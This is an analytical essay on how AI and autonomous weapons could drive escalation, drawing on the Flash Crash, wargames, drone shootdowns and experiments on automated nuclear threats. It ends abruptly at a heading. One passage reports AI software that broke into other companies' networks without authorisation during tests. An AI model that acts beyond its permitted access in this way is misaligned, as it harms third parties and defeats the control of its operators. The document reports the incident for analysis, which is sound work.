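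According to the regulators, a large investment fund started selling 75,000 futures contracts at 2:32 p.m. The contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, track the S&P 500 share index. The fund's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

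This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Its designers had treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but much of the volume came from firms passing the same contracts around. The program was reacting partly to the effects of its own sales. A warning system could make a similar mistake if it counted an adversary's reaction to its own side's alert as new evidence of an attack.

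At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers came back. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes because the pause did not cover them, and a few sold for a cent.

The five-second pause was far too short for people to confer. It seems to have worked by interrupting the programs' effect on one another, which in the model means lowering r, though there is no way to test what would have happened without it. Human judgement was not clearly a better remedy, since some investors made the fall worse by selling their own holdings, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out. The Center also calls high-frequency programs the main cause of the crash, but the regulators' report gave at least as much weight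 to the fund's order and the shortage of buyers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An exchange can halt all trading at once because every trade passes through its computers, but no operator has that control over rival armed forces. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges this and proposes a treaty under which all sides would build a circuit breaker into their software. The breaker would pause or scale back offensive action when a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon, rose too quickly. Surveillance would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening.

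A five-second trading halt does a trader little harm because everyone else has stopped too, but a navy that pauses may lose its ships if the other side's circuit breaker is faulty or missing. An attacker could also keep its operations just below the threshold that triggers a pause, a weakness acknowledged in the proposal. Getting two rivals to agree on a pause is a separate problem, but a state can limit how its own systems respond without an agreement. Such a limit would help if the rival's software were merely reacting, but it would not stop a planned attack.

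Markets can also undo some of the damage. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Price falls also tend to limit themselves, because low prices eventually attract buyers. The closest equivalent in a battle is that each side's supply of weapons shrinks as it fires them.

War looks safer than the stock market in one respect, because a trade takes a fraction of a second while ships and missiles take time to travel. If a missile takes eight minutes to arrive and each side fires only after being hit, ten successive strikes take 80 minutes. People could interrupt that if they wanted to and still had working communications. But exchanges could plausibly take only seconds between drones or ships that are already close together, or in jamming and cyberattacks. The Flash Crash is therefore good evidence that programs reacting to each other can produce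 a result nobody wanted, but it is little help in predicting how far such a process would go between two armed forces.

### Handing over the trigger

A flash war requires leaders to let machines fire on their own, and human players faced that choice in Schneider's wargames at the Hoover Institution. In the version that Lamparth and colleagues also gave to language models, 48 teams of experts advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. Chinese militia boats were manoeuvring dangerously around an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The commander wanted permission to use a new AI system that linked the ships' defences.

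The players' briefing, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), leans towards automation. It states that the existing human-run defences cannot keep up with the threats, and that the new system is 25% to 30% more effective when it fires without human approval. It also ranks protecting American lives above avoiding escalation. Some teams read that the system judged threats correctly 70% to 85% of the time, while others read 95% to 99%, and teams received different accounts of how well the crew had trained.

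Lamparth and colleagues found that neither the system's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on the human teams' choices. Schneider said in the interview that about 300 people had taken part in the continuing series. She said they generally did not trust the AI and preferred some human oversight even if it reduced effectiveness, but none wanted to give up the AI entirely. Keating played on the Chinese side in the autumn of 2025, with a system that had reached 95% accuracy in tests. All the groups in his session required a person to approve each shot, and they kept that rule however dangerous the crisis became.

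The Hoover games are fairly strong evidence that people are reluctant to hand over control, because teams on both sides of the scenario were reluctant despite a briefing that encouraged the opposite. But the teams were giving advice in a conference room and were not under real attack. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law expects that commanders who have only minutes to respond will defer to the machine until their approval becomes a formality. The games cannot settle whether this would happen, because a team could choose to require human approval without having to show that anyone would use it well.

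In the second part of the game, the AI system fires and kills people on the other side. The script makes this happen whatever the players recommended, so the game shows how people respond to such an accident but doesn't estimate how likely one is. The American teams' choices depended on whether China then seemed to want to seize more control around Taiwan or to return to normal. In the calmer version, China condemned the shooting but called for calm, and its boats withdrew. The teams apparently gave more weight to the other government's behaviour than to the accident, the kind of judgement an automatic response would leave out.

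### Not knowing how the rival's machines work

The 2023 CSIS games examined whether people become more dangerous when they don't understand a rival's AI. The 29 players advised Green, a nuclear-armed state whose treaty ally was in a dispute over territory at sea with Purple, another nuclear power. All players received the same briefing, except that some had an intelligence estimate of how far Purple relied on AI, while the others knew only that Purple used it.

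In the first round, players chose three responses from a list of 24. Those who knew about Purple's AI and those who did not showed no significant difference in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful those responses were overall. The two groups also made similar estimates of the risk of nuclear war in both later rounds. They differed clearly in the third round, after Purple had carried out widespread conventional strikes. Players who knew about the AI favoured limited strikes in return. The others struck harder, though without nuclear weapons, and argued that this would end the fighting sooner.

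In their discussions, players wanted more reconnaissance flights to find out what Purple was doing. They realised that Purple's automated warning system might classify the flights as preparation for an attack, but decided that the information was worth the risk. This is the first half of the loop that the fourth premise describes, and people started it knowingly.

CSIS argues that software trained on past cases is unlikely to predict war from a few extra reconnaissance flights, because such flights are common and wars are rare. However, software trained on too many simulated attacks would overestimate the danger.

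Some players suggested confusing Purple's decision software to slow the crisis down. Others worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software working from old information and giving worse advice. In her earlier games on cyberattacks and nuclear command, which had 580 players, Schneider found that the danger came less from fear than from the misplaced confidence that cyber operations can give people. A team that believes it has disabled the other side's software may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

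### What the games can and can't settle

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia in which several countries relied heavily on autonomous systems. It reports that the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. CSIS, by contrast, concluded from its wargames that AI is as likely to steady a crisis as to destabilise it.

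These findings conflict less than they seem to. RAND's game assumed that fast autonomous systems were already in the field, while the Hoover games tested whether people would switch them on. CSIS varied what players knew about the rival's AI, but it scripted Purple's moves in advance, and they became more violent whether Green showed restraint or escalated. This game could not produce a spiral between two automated systems, so the absence of one is not evidence against flash wars.

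The sample is also small, with 29 players split into groups of 14 and 15. If not knowing about a rival's AI doubled the share of players who chose a certain step, from 30% to 60%, a standard statistical test on groups this size would miss the difference more often than not. CSIS's findings of "no significant difference" therefore do not rule out large effects. The one significant result could be due to chance. CSIS reports six main comparisons, and even if there were no real differences, six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one "significant" result about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95^6). Players in the same room also influence one another, so their choices provide less evidence than those of 29 independent players would.

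Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, distinguish games that explore a new problem from games played many times to draw general conclusions. A single game such as RAND's is of the first kind. It can reveal an overlooked way for a crisis to go wrong, but it can't show how often that would happen. The Hoover series is closer to the second kind. League and Dawson write that small runs with uncontrolled variables, which would be unacceptable in other sciences, are normal in wargaming because games are expensive.

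A better test would have two teams write the rules for their own automated forces without seeing each other's, then run the two sets of rules against each other several hundred times. Researchers could measure r directly and see how often the teams managed to intervene. Language models did respond to each other in Payne's tournament, but they took untimed turns, so the tournament did not test speed either.

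### What machines can fire at each other today

No government publishes how much force its systems can use without human approval, and the settings of real weapons are secret. Public information suggests that two states could exchange only limited force through automated systems reacting to each other.

In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand that decision to a machine, now or in the future. But it also argues that machine speed is one way AI could make people more likely to choose war.

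Conventional forces have more freedom to automate. Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, and Patriot batteries can also engage targets in an automatic mode. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force but allows such defences to operate under supervision against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle. A few weapons go further, including the Israeli-made Harpy, which several countries have bought. It circles over an area and, without human approval, dives onto any enemy radar it detects.

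Most of these weapons would form a very short chain. An interceptor destroys an incoming missile but does not attack whoever launched it, so the other side's software has little to react to. In the model, r is then close to zero until a person orders another launch. The chain could grow longer if an automatic defence hit an aircraft with people on board, as Patriot did in 2003, but so far retaliating for such a mistake has required a human decision.

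Two developments could change this. The United States is working on fleets of cheap AI-enabled drones to resist an invasion of Taiwan, according to Keating, and China could answer with its own. Altmann and Sauer had in mind large numbers of armed drones close together. The other possibility is cyberattacks, which distance hardly slows. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts that software from OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. The victims were businesses and no system struck back automatically, but an intrusion that nobody ordered could be the first move in an exchange between states.

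The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the closest so far to a real test of automated systems reacting to each other. Keating calls it probably the first armed conflict between nuclear-armed rivals in which both used AI-assisted weapons and AI-generated misinformation. False reports spread widely on social media and pushed both sides towards more aggressive positions. The fighting lasted four days before a ceasefire, so leaders had far more time than they would in a flash war.

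## Autonomous weapons and the cost of using force

Leaders can also start a clash on purpose. The fifth premise is that autonomous weapons make them more willing to do so by putting fewer of their own soldiers at risk.

### Four kinds of cost

Autonomous weapons could let a state use force with fewer deaths among its soldiers, less money, less opposition at home or less blame. Most of the evidence concerns remotely piloted drones, and very little concerns weapons that choose their own targets. Both keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, so findings about casualties probably apply to both, but findings about money and blame may not.

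Drones are often cheaper to buy than the aircraft they replace. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, puts a crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane at $17 million and a Predator drone with similar abilities at just over $4 million. Some drones are expensive, however, and one US Navy model cost $130 million. A remotely piloted drone also still needs a trained crew, whereas one person might supervise a group of autonomous aircraft.

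Autonomy could make the most difference to how blame is assigned. Investigators of a drone strike can ask the pilot what he saw and who gave the order, but after an autonomous strike, a government could blame the software, its manufacturer or the officer who switched it on. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, add that with fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and even a country's own leaders would find it harder to learn about war crimes. They also think that "human in the loop" increasingly describes someone who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing.

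Simmons-Edler and colleagues report at least 24 models of loitering munition, the class of weapon that includes the Harpy, in 16 countries. Governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used these weapons in battle without human oversight, so researchers study remotely piloted drones instead.

### Whether cheaper force means more force

The argument is that leaders avoid some wars because voters object when soldiers die. If machines do the fighting, fewer soldiers die and the opposition is weaker, so leaders may use force in disputes over which they would not have risked soldiers' lives. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that a strong state could then attack a weak one with less opposition at home, and that the weak state, unable to kill the attacker's soldiers, might turn to terrorism or assassination. Between states of similar strength, they expect more small conflicts,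 any of which could grow into a larger war.

They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Greater accuracy would therefore not solve the problem, and more capable weapons would make it worse by replacing more soldiers.

The size of this effect depends on how much of the attacker's losses in a war would be military casualties. If the other side can bomb the attacker's cities, sparing a few pilots makes little difference. The argument therefore fits a strong state attacking a weak one better than it fits a crisis between nuclear powers, although even nuclear powers can fight over a drone or a patrol boat without expecting to lose a city.

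Surveys give some support to the first part of the argument, that risking fewer soldiers makes force more popular. Lawfare reports that the political scientist James Igoe Walsh recruited 1,248 Americans online and randomly assigned each of them a hypothetical news story to read. A guest post in The American Prospect, apparently about the same experiment, reports that the prospect of military casualties lowered support for using force, while the option of using drones instead of soldiers raised it noticeably. The possibility of civilian casualties lowered support most. If this holds more widely, a government whose autonomous weapon killed bystanders could lose more support than it gained by protecting soldiers.

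Those respondents were not a random sample of Americans. Walsh and Schulzke ran further experiments in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* and describe the effects of drones on support as "important but nuanced". McDonald and Walsh (2020) argue that such research may overstate the effect, because leaders may choose drones for conflicts in which ground troops would face unusual danger. An experiment that changes the weapon but keeps the conflict the same can therefore mislead.

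Officials' views matter more than those of survey respondents, and Lin-Greenberg cites studies in which American presidents and national security officials were also readier to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), suggests that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky. If that impression is wrong, leaders could start a conflict that is far more damaging than they expected.

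### Losing a machine

Protecting soldiers could also reduce escalation, because a government that loses a machine has less reason to retaliate than one that loses a crew. Lin-Greenberg tested this in seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. In each game, a fictional state, Katunia, shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

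All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Even with only seven teams, this split is unlikely to be chance. If three of the seven would have recommended strikes either way, random assignment would put all three in the group that lost a crew only once in 35 times.

The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and shows of force. Some players joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". Players on two of the teams that lost a crew sounded angry, but most of the discussion on every team was about practical matters such as deterring further attacks, avoiding a larger conflict and protecting America's reputation.

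Three of the drone teams worried about looking weak, so they might not have shown the same restraint after a second incident. One team planned to send fighter jets to escort later drone flights and threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. Another shootdown could then have killed a pilot or forced the team to choose between carrying out its threat and backing down. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones.

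A survey experiment with 158 American officers gave a similar result. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a pilot, even if rescuers saved the pilot. Something besides a pilot's death seems to matter, perhaps the attacker's willingness to kill one.

Lin-Greenberg also compares two real incidents from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The contrast fits his theory, although Russia may also have responded more strongly because the jet was the second aircraft it had lost to Turkey in a few weeks.

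The players in the experiments were American military planners, but politicians, who have to think about voters, would usually make the final decision. The theory also covers only the loss of a drone, not an attack by one. A country whose citizens die in a drone strike has much the same reasons to retaliate as if a pilot had dropped the bomb.

### The Global Hawk

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy Global Hawk drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. The next day President Trump wrote on Twitter that American forces had been ready to hit three sites in Iran when a general told him that 150 people would die. He said he stopped the strike ten minutes before it was due because it was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone (Fortune, 2019).

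Some details are uncertain. Trump later told NBC that he had not given final approval and that no planes were in the air, but the German broadcaster DW cited earlier reports that planes and ships had already mobilised for the strikes. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

Lin-Greenberg counts this as restraint, and Trump said that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. Iran may have reasoned similarly. According to the radio station WOAI (2019), Iran said it had refrained from shooting down an American P-8 patrol plane flying near the drone with 35 people aboard.

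But the incident also supports the opposing argument. If Iran fired at the drone because it had no crew, sending a drone made the shootdown more likely. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone because they expected a mild response. And by Trump's account, losing a drone still brought the United States within minutes of an attack that could have killed 150 people.

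### More clashes, each less dangerous

Drones could therefore cause more clashes but make each one less likely to escalate. Lin-Greenberg argues for both effects. In a talk described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he said drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense conflicts.

Whether the overall danger rises depends on which effect is larger. Suppose two rivals have 10 clashes a year between crewed aircraft, and each clash has a 2% chance of leading to war. The chance of war in a year is

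1 − 0.98^10 = 18%.

Now suppose drones replace the crewed aircraft, clashes rise to 40 a year, and the chance that each one leads to war falls to 0.4%. The yearly chance of war is then 1 − 0.996^40, or 15%. With 60 clashes it would be 21%. In this example, drones make war less likely if there are no more than about 50 clashes a year, five times the original number. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

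To measure how drones affect escalation, researchers would need a record of crewed and uncrewed military flights near a rival's territory, including flights on which nothing happened, and of how the aircraft's owner responded to each shootdown. They would also need to know whether each drone replaced a crewed aircraft or flew a mission that no government would have risked a crew on, because replacements reduce the danger and extra missions add to it. Armed forces hold most of this information. Public records are also incomplete because a government can hide the loss of a drone more easily than the death of a pilot.

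The calculation also treats each clash as independent, which is probably too optimistic. A government that has ignored the loss of nine drones may feel it has to respond to the loss of a tenth.

### Drones across borders since 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows that drones do not necessarily keep a conflict small. India opened the fighting with missile and air strikes, both countries sent large numbers of drones across the border, and the ceasefire came only after each side had attacked the other's air bases. The drones may have given leaders an option short of sending pilots across the border, but it is hard to tell what difference they made because missiles and crewed aircraft were involved from the first night.

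The incidents along NATO's eastern border better fit the idea of frequent, minor clashes. In September 2025, around 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland, and Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Poland asked its allies for formal consultations, Russia denied targeting Polish territory, and neither side attacked the other in response.

Similar incidents continued in 2026. Romania said its forces had shot down three Russian drones in one July weekend (Weeks, 2026, *Romania Starts Shooting Down Stray Drones From Ukraine War That Enter Its Airspace*). It summoned the Russian ambassador, showed him fragments of a drone and declared a Russian diplomat persona non grata. On 15 September NATO jets shot down a drone that had spent about 30 minutes over Lithuania and was probably carrying explosives. *NATO jets down drone over Lithuania after alliance warns strikes will drive* (The Korea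 Times, 2026) reports that the drone had most likely come from Belarus, but its origin and purpose were still under investigation.

Not all of the drones were Russian. *NATO Fighter Jets Shoot Down Drone In Lithuanian Airspace* (Weeks, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones have also come down over Estonia and Latvia after defenders fired on them. A government that does not know whose drone it has destroyed, or whether the drone was off course, has good reason to wait before responding. Such cases are also legally difficult. *Drones Over Europe* (van Benthem and Schmitt, 2026) examines how the international ban on the use of force applies to unintended harm.

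All these responses were mild, as Lin-Greenberg would predict, but NATO members have strong reasons to avoid war with Russia whether or not the aircraft involved have crews. On the day of the Lithuanian shootdown, a Russian frigate fired flares at a crewed Danish military helicopter, and Denmark also responded by summoning the ambassador. The evidence that drones make clashes more frequent is stronger, because Russia is very unlikely to have sent 20 crewed bombers over Poland just to see how NATO would respond.

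Drone losses have been much heavier in the war with Iran. Anews' *Iran says it has shot down another US drone* (2026) reports that by late October 2026 Iran claimed to have destroyed 14 Predators and more than 50 of the larger Reaper drones since February. Nobody has verified the figures, but a research service of the US Congress reports that the United States has acknowledged that dozens of its aircraft and drones were lost or damaged. The losses are weak evidence about restraint because the two countries were already at war and attacking each other for other reasons.

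None of these incidents is known to have involved a weapon that picked its own target. They show how governments respond to uncrewed aircraft, but not how they would respond if an attacker blamed a deadly strike on its software.

### When retaliatory forces become easier to find

Autonomous systems could also make a crisis more dangerous by threatening the weapons a country would use to retaliate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the analyst Nikita Lalwani calls the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack the "cornerstone of nuclear deterrence". In the earlier example, weakening this ability enough to raise the loss from being struck first from 100 to 150 would lower the strike threshold from 0.6 to 0.4, even if nobody misread anything.

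In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) examined this danger for RAND after three workshops with experts on AI and nuclear weapons. Russia and China rely heavily on missiles carried on large vehicles, because moving launchers are hard to destroy. AI could help an enemy track the launchers by combining data from satellites, drones and other sensors.

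An attacker that finds a launcher must also hit it before it drives away. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes, but less than 6 square kilometres after two. Using RAND's model, Geist and Lohn estimated that an attacker would need three large nuclear warheads, or five smaller ones, to cover one launcher with submarine missiles that take ten minutes to arrive. Cruise missiles fired from nearby would need only one or two warheads. If weapons could arrive within a few minutes, even conventional ones might work, which would make the threat much more believable because the attacker would not have to use nuclear weapons first.

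Autonomous drones could watch a target from close by for long periods and perhaps carry the weapons to attack it. In June 2025, Ukraine launched small drones from lorries inside Russia and damaged long-range bombers that can deliver nuclear weapons while they were parked on their airfields. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Parked bombers, though, are much easier targets than hidden missiles.

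### How good the tracking would have to be

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its opponent's retaliatory weapons at once. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Even at 99% per launcher, there is about a 40% chance that at least one survives, and a single missile might carry several warheads.

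The defender can also make tracking harder. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, lists decoys, camouflage, tunnels, movement at night and attacks on satellites. Submarines are even harder to find, because the ocean is vast and noisy. At Geist and Lohn's workshops, a group of mostly nuclear experts thought AI could track retaliatory forces well enough to threaten them. Another group, which included a specialist in AI-generated fakes, disagreed because defenders could fool the software.

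Others are less confident that submarines will stay hidden. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect passing submarines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that software that can reliably locate submarines could weaken a country's confidence that it can retaliate.

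An attacker might accept that a few enemy missiles would survive its first strike if it could shoot them down. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a post on pimpale's personal blog, puts American defences at 44 interceptors with a 55% chance of success each, enough to stop about 24 warheads if each interceptor aimed at a different one. Defence is also expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the other side can build more missiles. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a country with a large lead in AI could reverse this ratio by automating military research and development. That depends on a lead that no country has shown and on interceptors that nobody has built.

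The technical objections make a successful disarming strike against a large arsenal unlikely for now. They are less reassuring for a country with a few dozen weapons, and fear of such a strike is still dangerous. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can be destabilising if it merely looks capable, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. They think worries about American technology have already pushed Russia back towards large missiles in fixed silos, which it may have to launch before an attack arrives. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says there is still too little evidence to measure AI's effect on stability, but predicts that countries that doubt their ability to retaliate will take more risks with automation.

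Fear can also affect what a country does with its launchers in a crisis. Russia and China keep their mobile missiles at their bases in peacetime, according to the same blog, so an attacker striking without warning would not need to track them. The obvious precaution is to send them out early, but that could start the kind of spiral Jervis described.

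## Threats and signals of restraint when machines are involved

A government that sends out its launchers as a precaution can try to prevent that spiral by telling its rival what it is doing and holding back elsewhere. The sixth premise is that such signals get lost when software interprets them or carries them out. Researchers do not seem to have tested this directly, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning about how signals work.

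A rival has to notice a signal before it can believe it, and software mainly affects whether the rival notices. Whether the rival believes the signal depends more on what the sender gives up or risks by sending it, because a step that a hostile state could take just as easily is very weak evidence of restraint.

### Four ways to calm a crisis

A state can signal restraint by doing less than it could. Suppose a navy loses a patrol boat and destroys one coastal radar in return, although it could have destroyed twelve. A person who knows about the other eleven can see that the response was limited. Software that logs only hostile acts will record another missile strike, unless its designers also gave it data on what the navy could have hit. Automation may help the responding side limit its response, since an autonomous weapon will not attack a second radar out of anger. But planning software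 that looks only for the most efficient weapon could obscure this signal, as in Herzog's scenario of a strike reassigned to a submarine off the Chinese coast.

A visible pause is hard to interpret, because armies also go quiet while they reload or just before they attack. Software trained on past offensives might treat a sudden silence as a sign of an attack. An automated force could stop along a whole front within seconds, which a human army with broken radios could not. The rival might still wonder whether the force had been ordered to stop or had been halted by a software failure or the rival's own cyberattack. Announcing the pause in advance, with a start and end time, would remove much of that doubt.

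Software can speed up a private message, but it can also lose part of the meaning. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 made a conditional offer, and a summary that dropped the condition would have misled Kennedy about the deal. A leader who suspects that a program drafted a letter may doubt that the sender chose the words, or even read them.

Admitting an error normally embarrasses a government, which is partly why others believe the admission. Blaming software is less embarrassing and therefore less convincing. The government may also not know what went wrong. It can question a pilot within the hour, but engineers could need weeks to find out why a machine-learning program chose a certain action. The models in Payne's tournament never admitted an accident.

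### A drone across the border

Suppose a surveillance drone from one country flies 20 kilometres into another and heads towards an airbase. The second country must work out whether its neighbour ordered the flight, an operator made a mistake or the drone malfunctioned. Its analysts use past incidents to estimate the chances at 20%, 40% and 40%.

They then consider the drone's course. They think a drone would head for the airbase in 60% of ordered flights, 20% of mistakes and 10% of malfunctions. The chance that the neighbour ordered this one is therefore

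(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 50%.

The neighbour now telephones to apologise. If a government that had ordered the flight would be half as likely to apologise as one that had not, the estimate falls to 33%. Suppose instead that the neighbour apologises, hands over the flight plan and grounds every drone in the area for a day. A government with hostile plans might be only a tenth as likely to do all that as one without them.

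| Evidence | Ordered | Mistake | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past incidents only | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Course towards the airbase | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Course and an apology | 33% | 44% | 22% |
| Course, apology, flight plan and grounding | 9% | 61% | 30% |

These figures are invented, but they show why a costly signal has more effect than one that is easy to send. They also show how a signal can get lost, since air-defence software that receives only the radar track will still report 50% after the foreign ministry has taken the call.

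The second country can respond before it settles the question. Shooting the drone down over its own territory is defensible under all three explanations and leaves time to find out more. Bombing the launch site, however, makes sense only if the neighbour ordered the flight.

A fourth explanation is that an autonomous drone's software chose the route itself while following a general instruction, such as to locate radars. In that case nobody ordered the crossing and nothing malfunctioned. The neighbour might truthfully say it doesn't know what happened, but this would sound evasive. And if governments get used to accepting malfunctions as an excuse, states will offer the same excuse for flights they ordered, until an apology no longer helps show whether a flight was deliberate. Twenty drones in one night, as over Poland in 2025, are harder to explain as separate faults, though jamming could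 send many off course at once.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

Threats also have to be believable, and a nuclear threat against another nuclear power often isn't, because carrying it out would probably bring devastating retaliation. Schelling argued that a state can make such threats more believable by giving up some control. In one of his examples, two mountain climbers are roped together. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where both might slip. In a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can throw the steering wheel out of the window. If the other driver sees this, he knows he has to swerve to avoid a crash.

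The target does not have to be certain that the threat is real. Let q be its estimate of the chance that crossing the other side's red line leads to a nuclear strike, N its loss from such a strike, and V what it would lose by backing down. It should back down when

q × N > V.

If N is 1,000 and V is 30, a 3% chance is enough, so the target might respond to a small increase in risk.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies this logic to machines. States can already raise the risk by keeping missiles on high alert or letting junior officers launch them, but a person still has to decide to fire. A computer programmed to launch does not take its own side's destruction into account. People would still have to build such a system, switch it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it, so the commitment would never be complete. The threat would also work only if the target knew about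 the machine and believed it was on.

### Testing an automated nuclear threat

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the published version of the research, reports three experiments in Britain. All use the same scenario, in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, people decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detects a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm the threat in both versions, and in the second they also confirm that the system is switched on.

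| Sample | Expected nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing it | Expected accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

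In the first experiment, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 11% when it was not. The second experiment left out a sentence stressing that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which made the two threats more alike. The MPs read both versions in random order because there were too few of them to split into groups.

The first experiment also included a vaguer threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear use. Both explicit threats were more credible than the vague one and made people more willing to back down. The 2025 paper also reports that the automated threat, compared with the vague one, made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favour higher military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz found no such differences between the automated and human-controlled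 threats, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits.

The most important results, those for MPs, fit the theory least well. Automation is supposed to work by making nuclear use seem more likely, but the MPs put that chance at about 39% for both threats. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, or may have thought that voters would forgive them for backing down from something unprecedented. Either is possible, but the result could also be due to chance. If automation had no effect on any of the three outcomes, and the outcomes were independent, at least one would still differ this much about 6% of the time (1 − 0.98^3).

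In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, written for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This summarizes the first experiment fairly but oversimplifies the other two. The article's larger warning is that Russia or another state could use automation to protect a conquest, whereas earlier discussion mostly concerned retaliation. The experiments support the idea that a state might be tempted to do this, but they don't show that the threat would work on a cabinet that had debated it for days. The experiments also included confirmation by intelligence agencies, which removed the doubt that a real government would feel first.

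### More credible, but harder to stop

Even in the first experiment, between 42% and 47% of people supported crossing the line. Suppose, loosely following those figures, that NATO intervenes 47% of the time against a human-controlled threat and 42% of the time against an automated one. Suppose also that a human leader would carry out the threat in 10% of those cases, while the machine would do so in 90% and would fire by mistake in 1% of the cases in which NATO stays out. The chance of nuclear use is then

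human control: 0.47 × 0.10 = 4.7%

automation: 0.42 × 0.90 + 0.58 × 0.01 = 38.4%.

The threatening state gets its way 5 percentage points more often, but the risk of nuclear war is about eight times as high. To bring that risk below 4.7%, automation would have to deter NATO so well that NATO intervened only about 4% of the time.

The MPs thought nuclear use less likely than not, even after reading that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. Defenders of automation could argue that NATO would hardly ever intervene if it knew the machine would almost certainly fire, but leaders who share the MPs' doubt could cross the line, believing the threat is a bluff, when nobody can stop the response. A human leader whose bluff fails can still back down, and in Payne's tournament nuclear moves made the opponent de-escalate only about a quarter of the time.

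Instead of backing down, the target can also try to disable the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Schneider's wargames on cyberattacks and nuclear command, in which many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. AI Frontiers adds that an opponent could manipulate a launch system by feeding it false data, and that engineers have found it very hard to make AI resistant to this.

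### What Perimeter did

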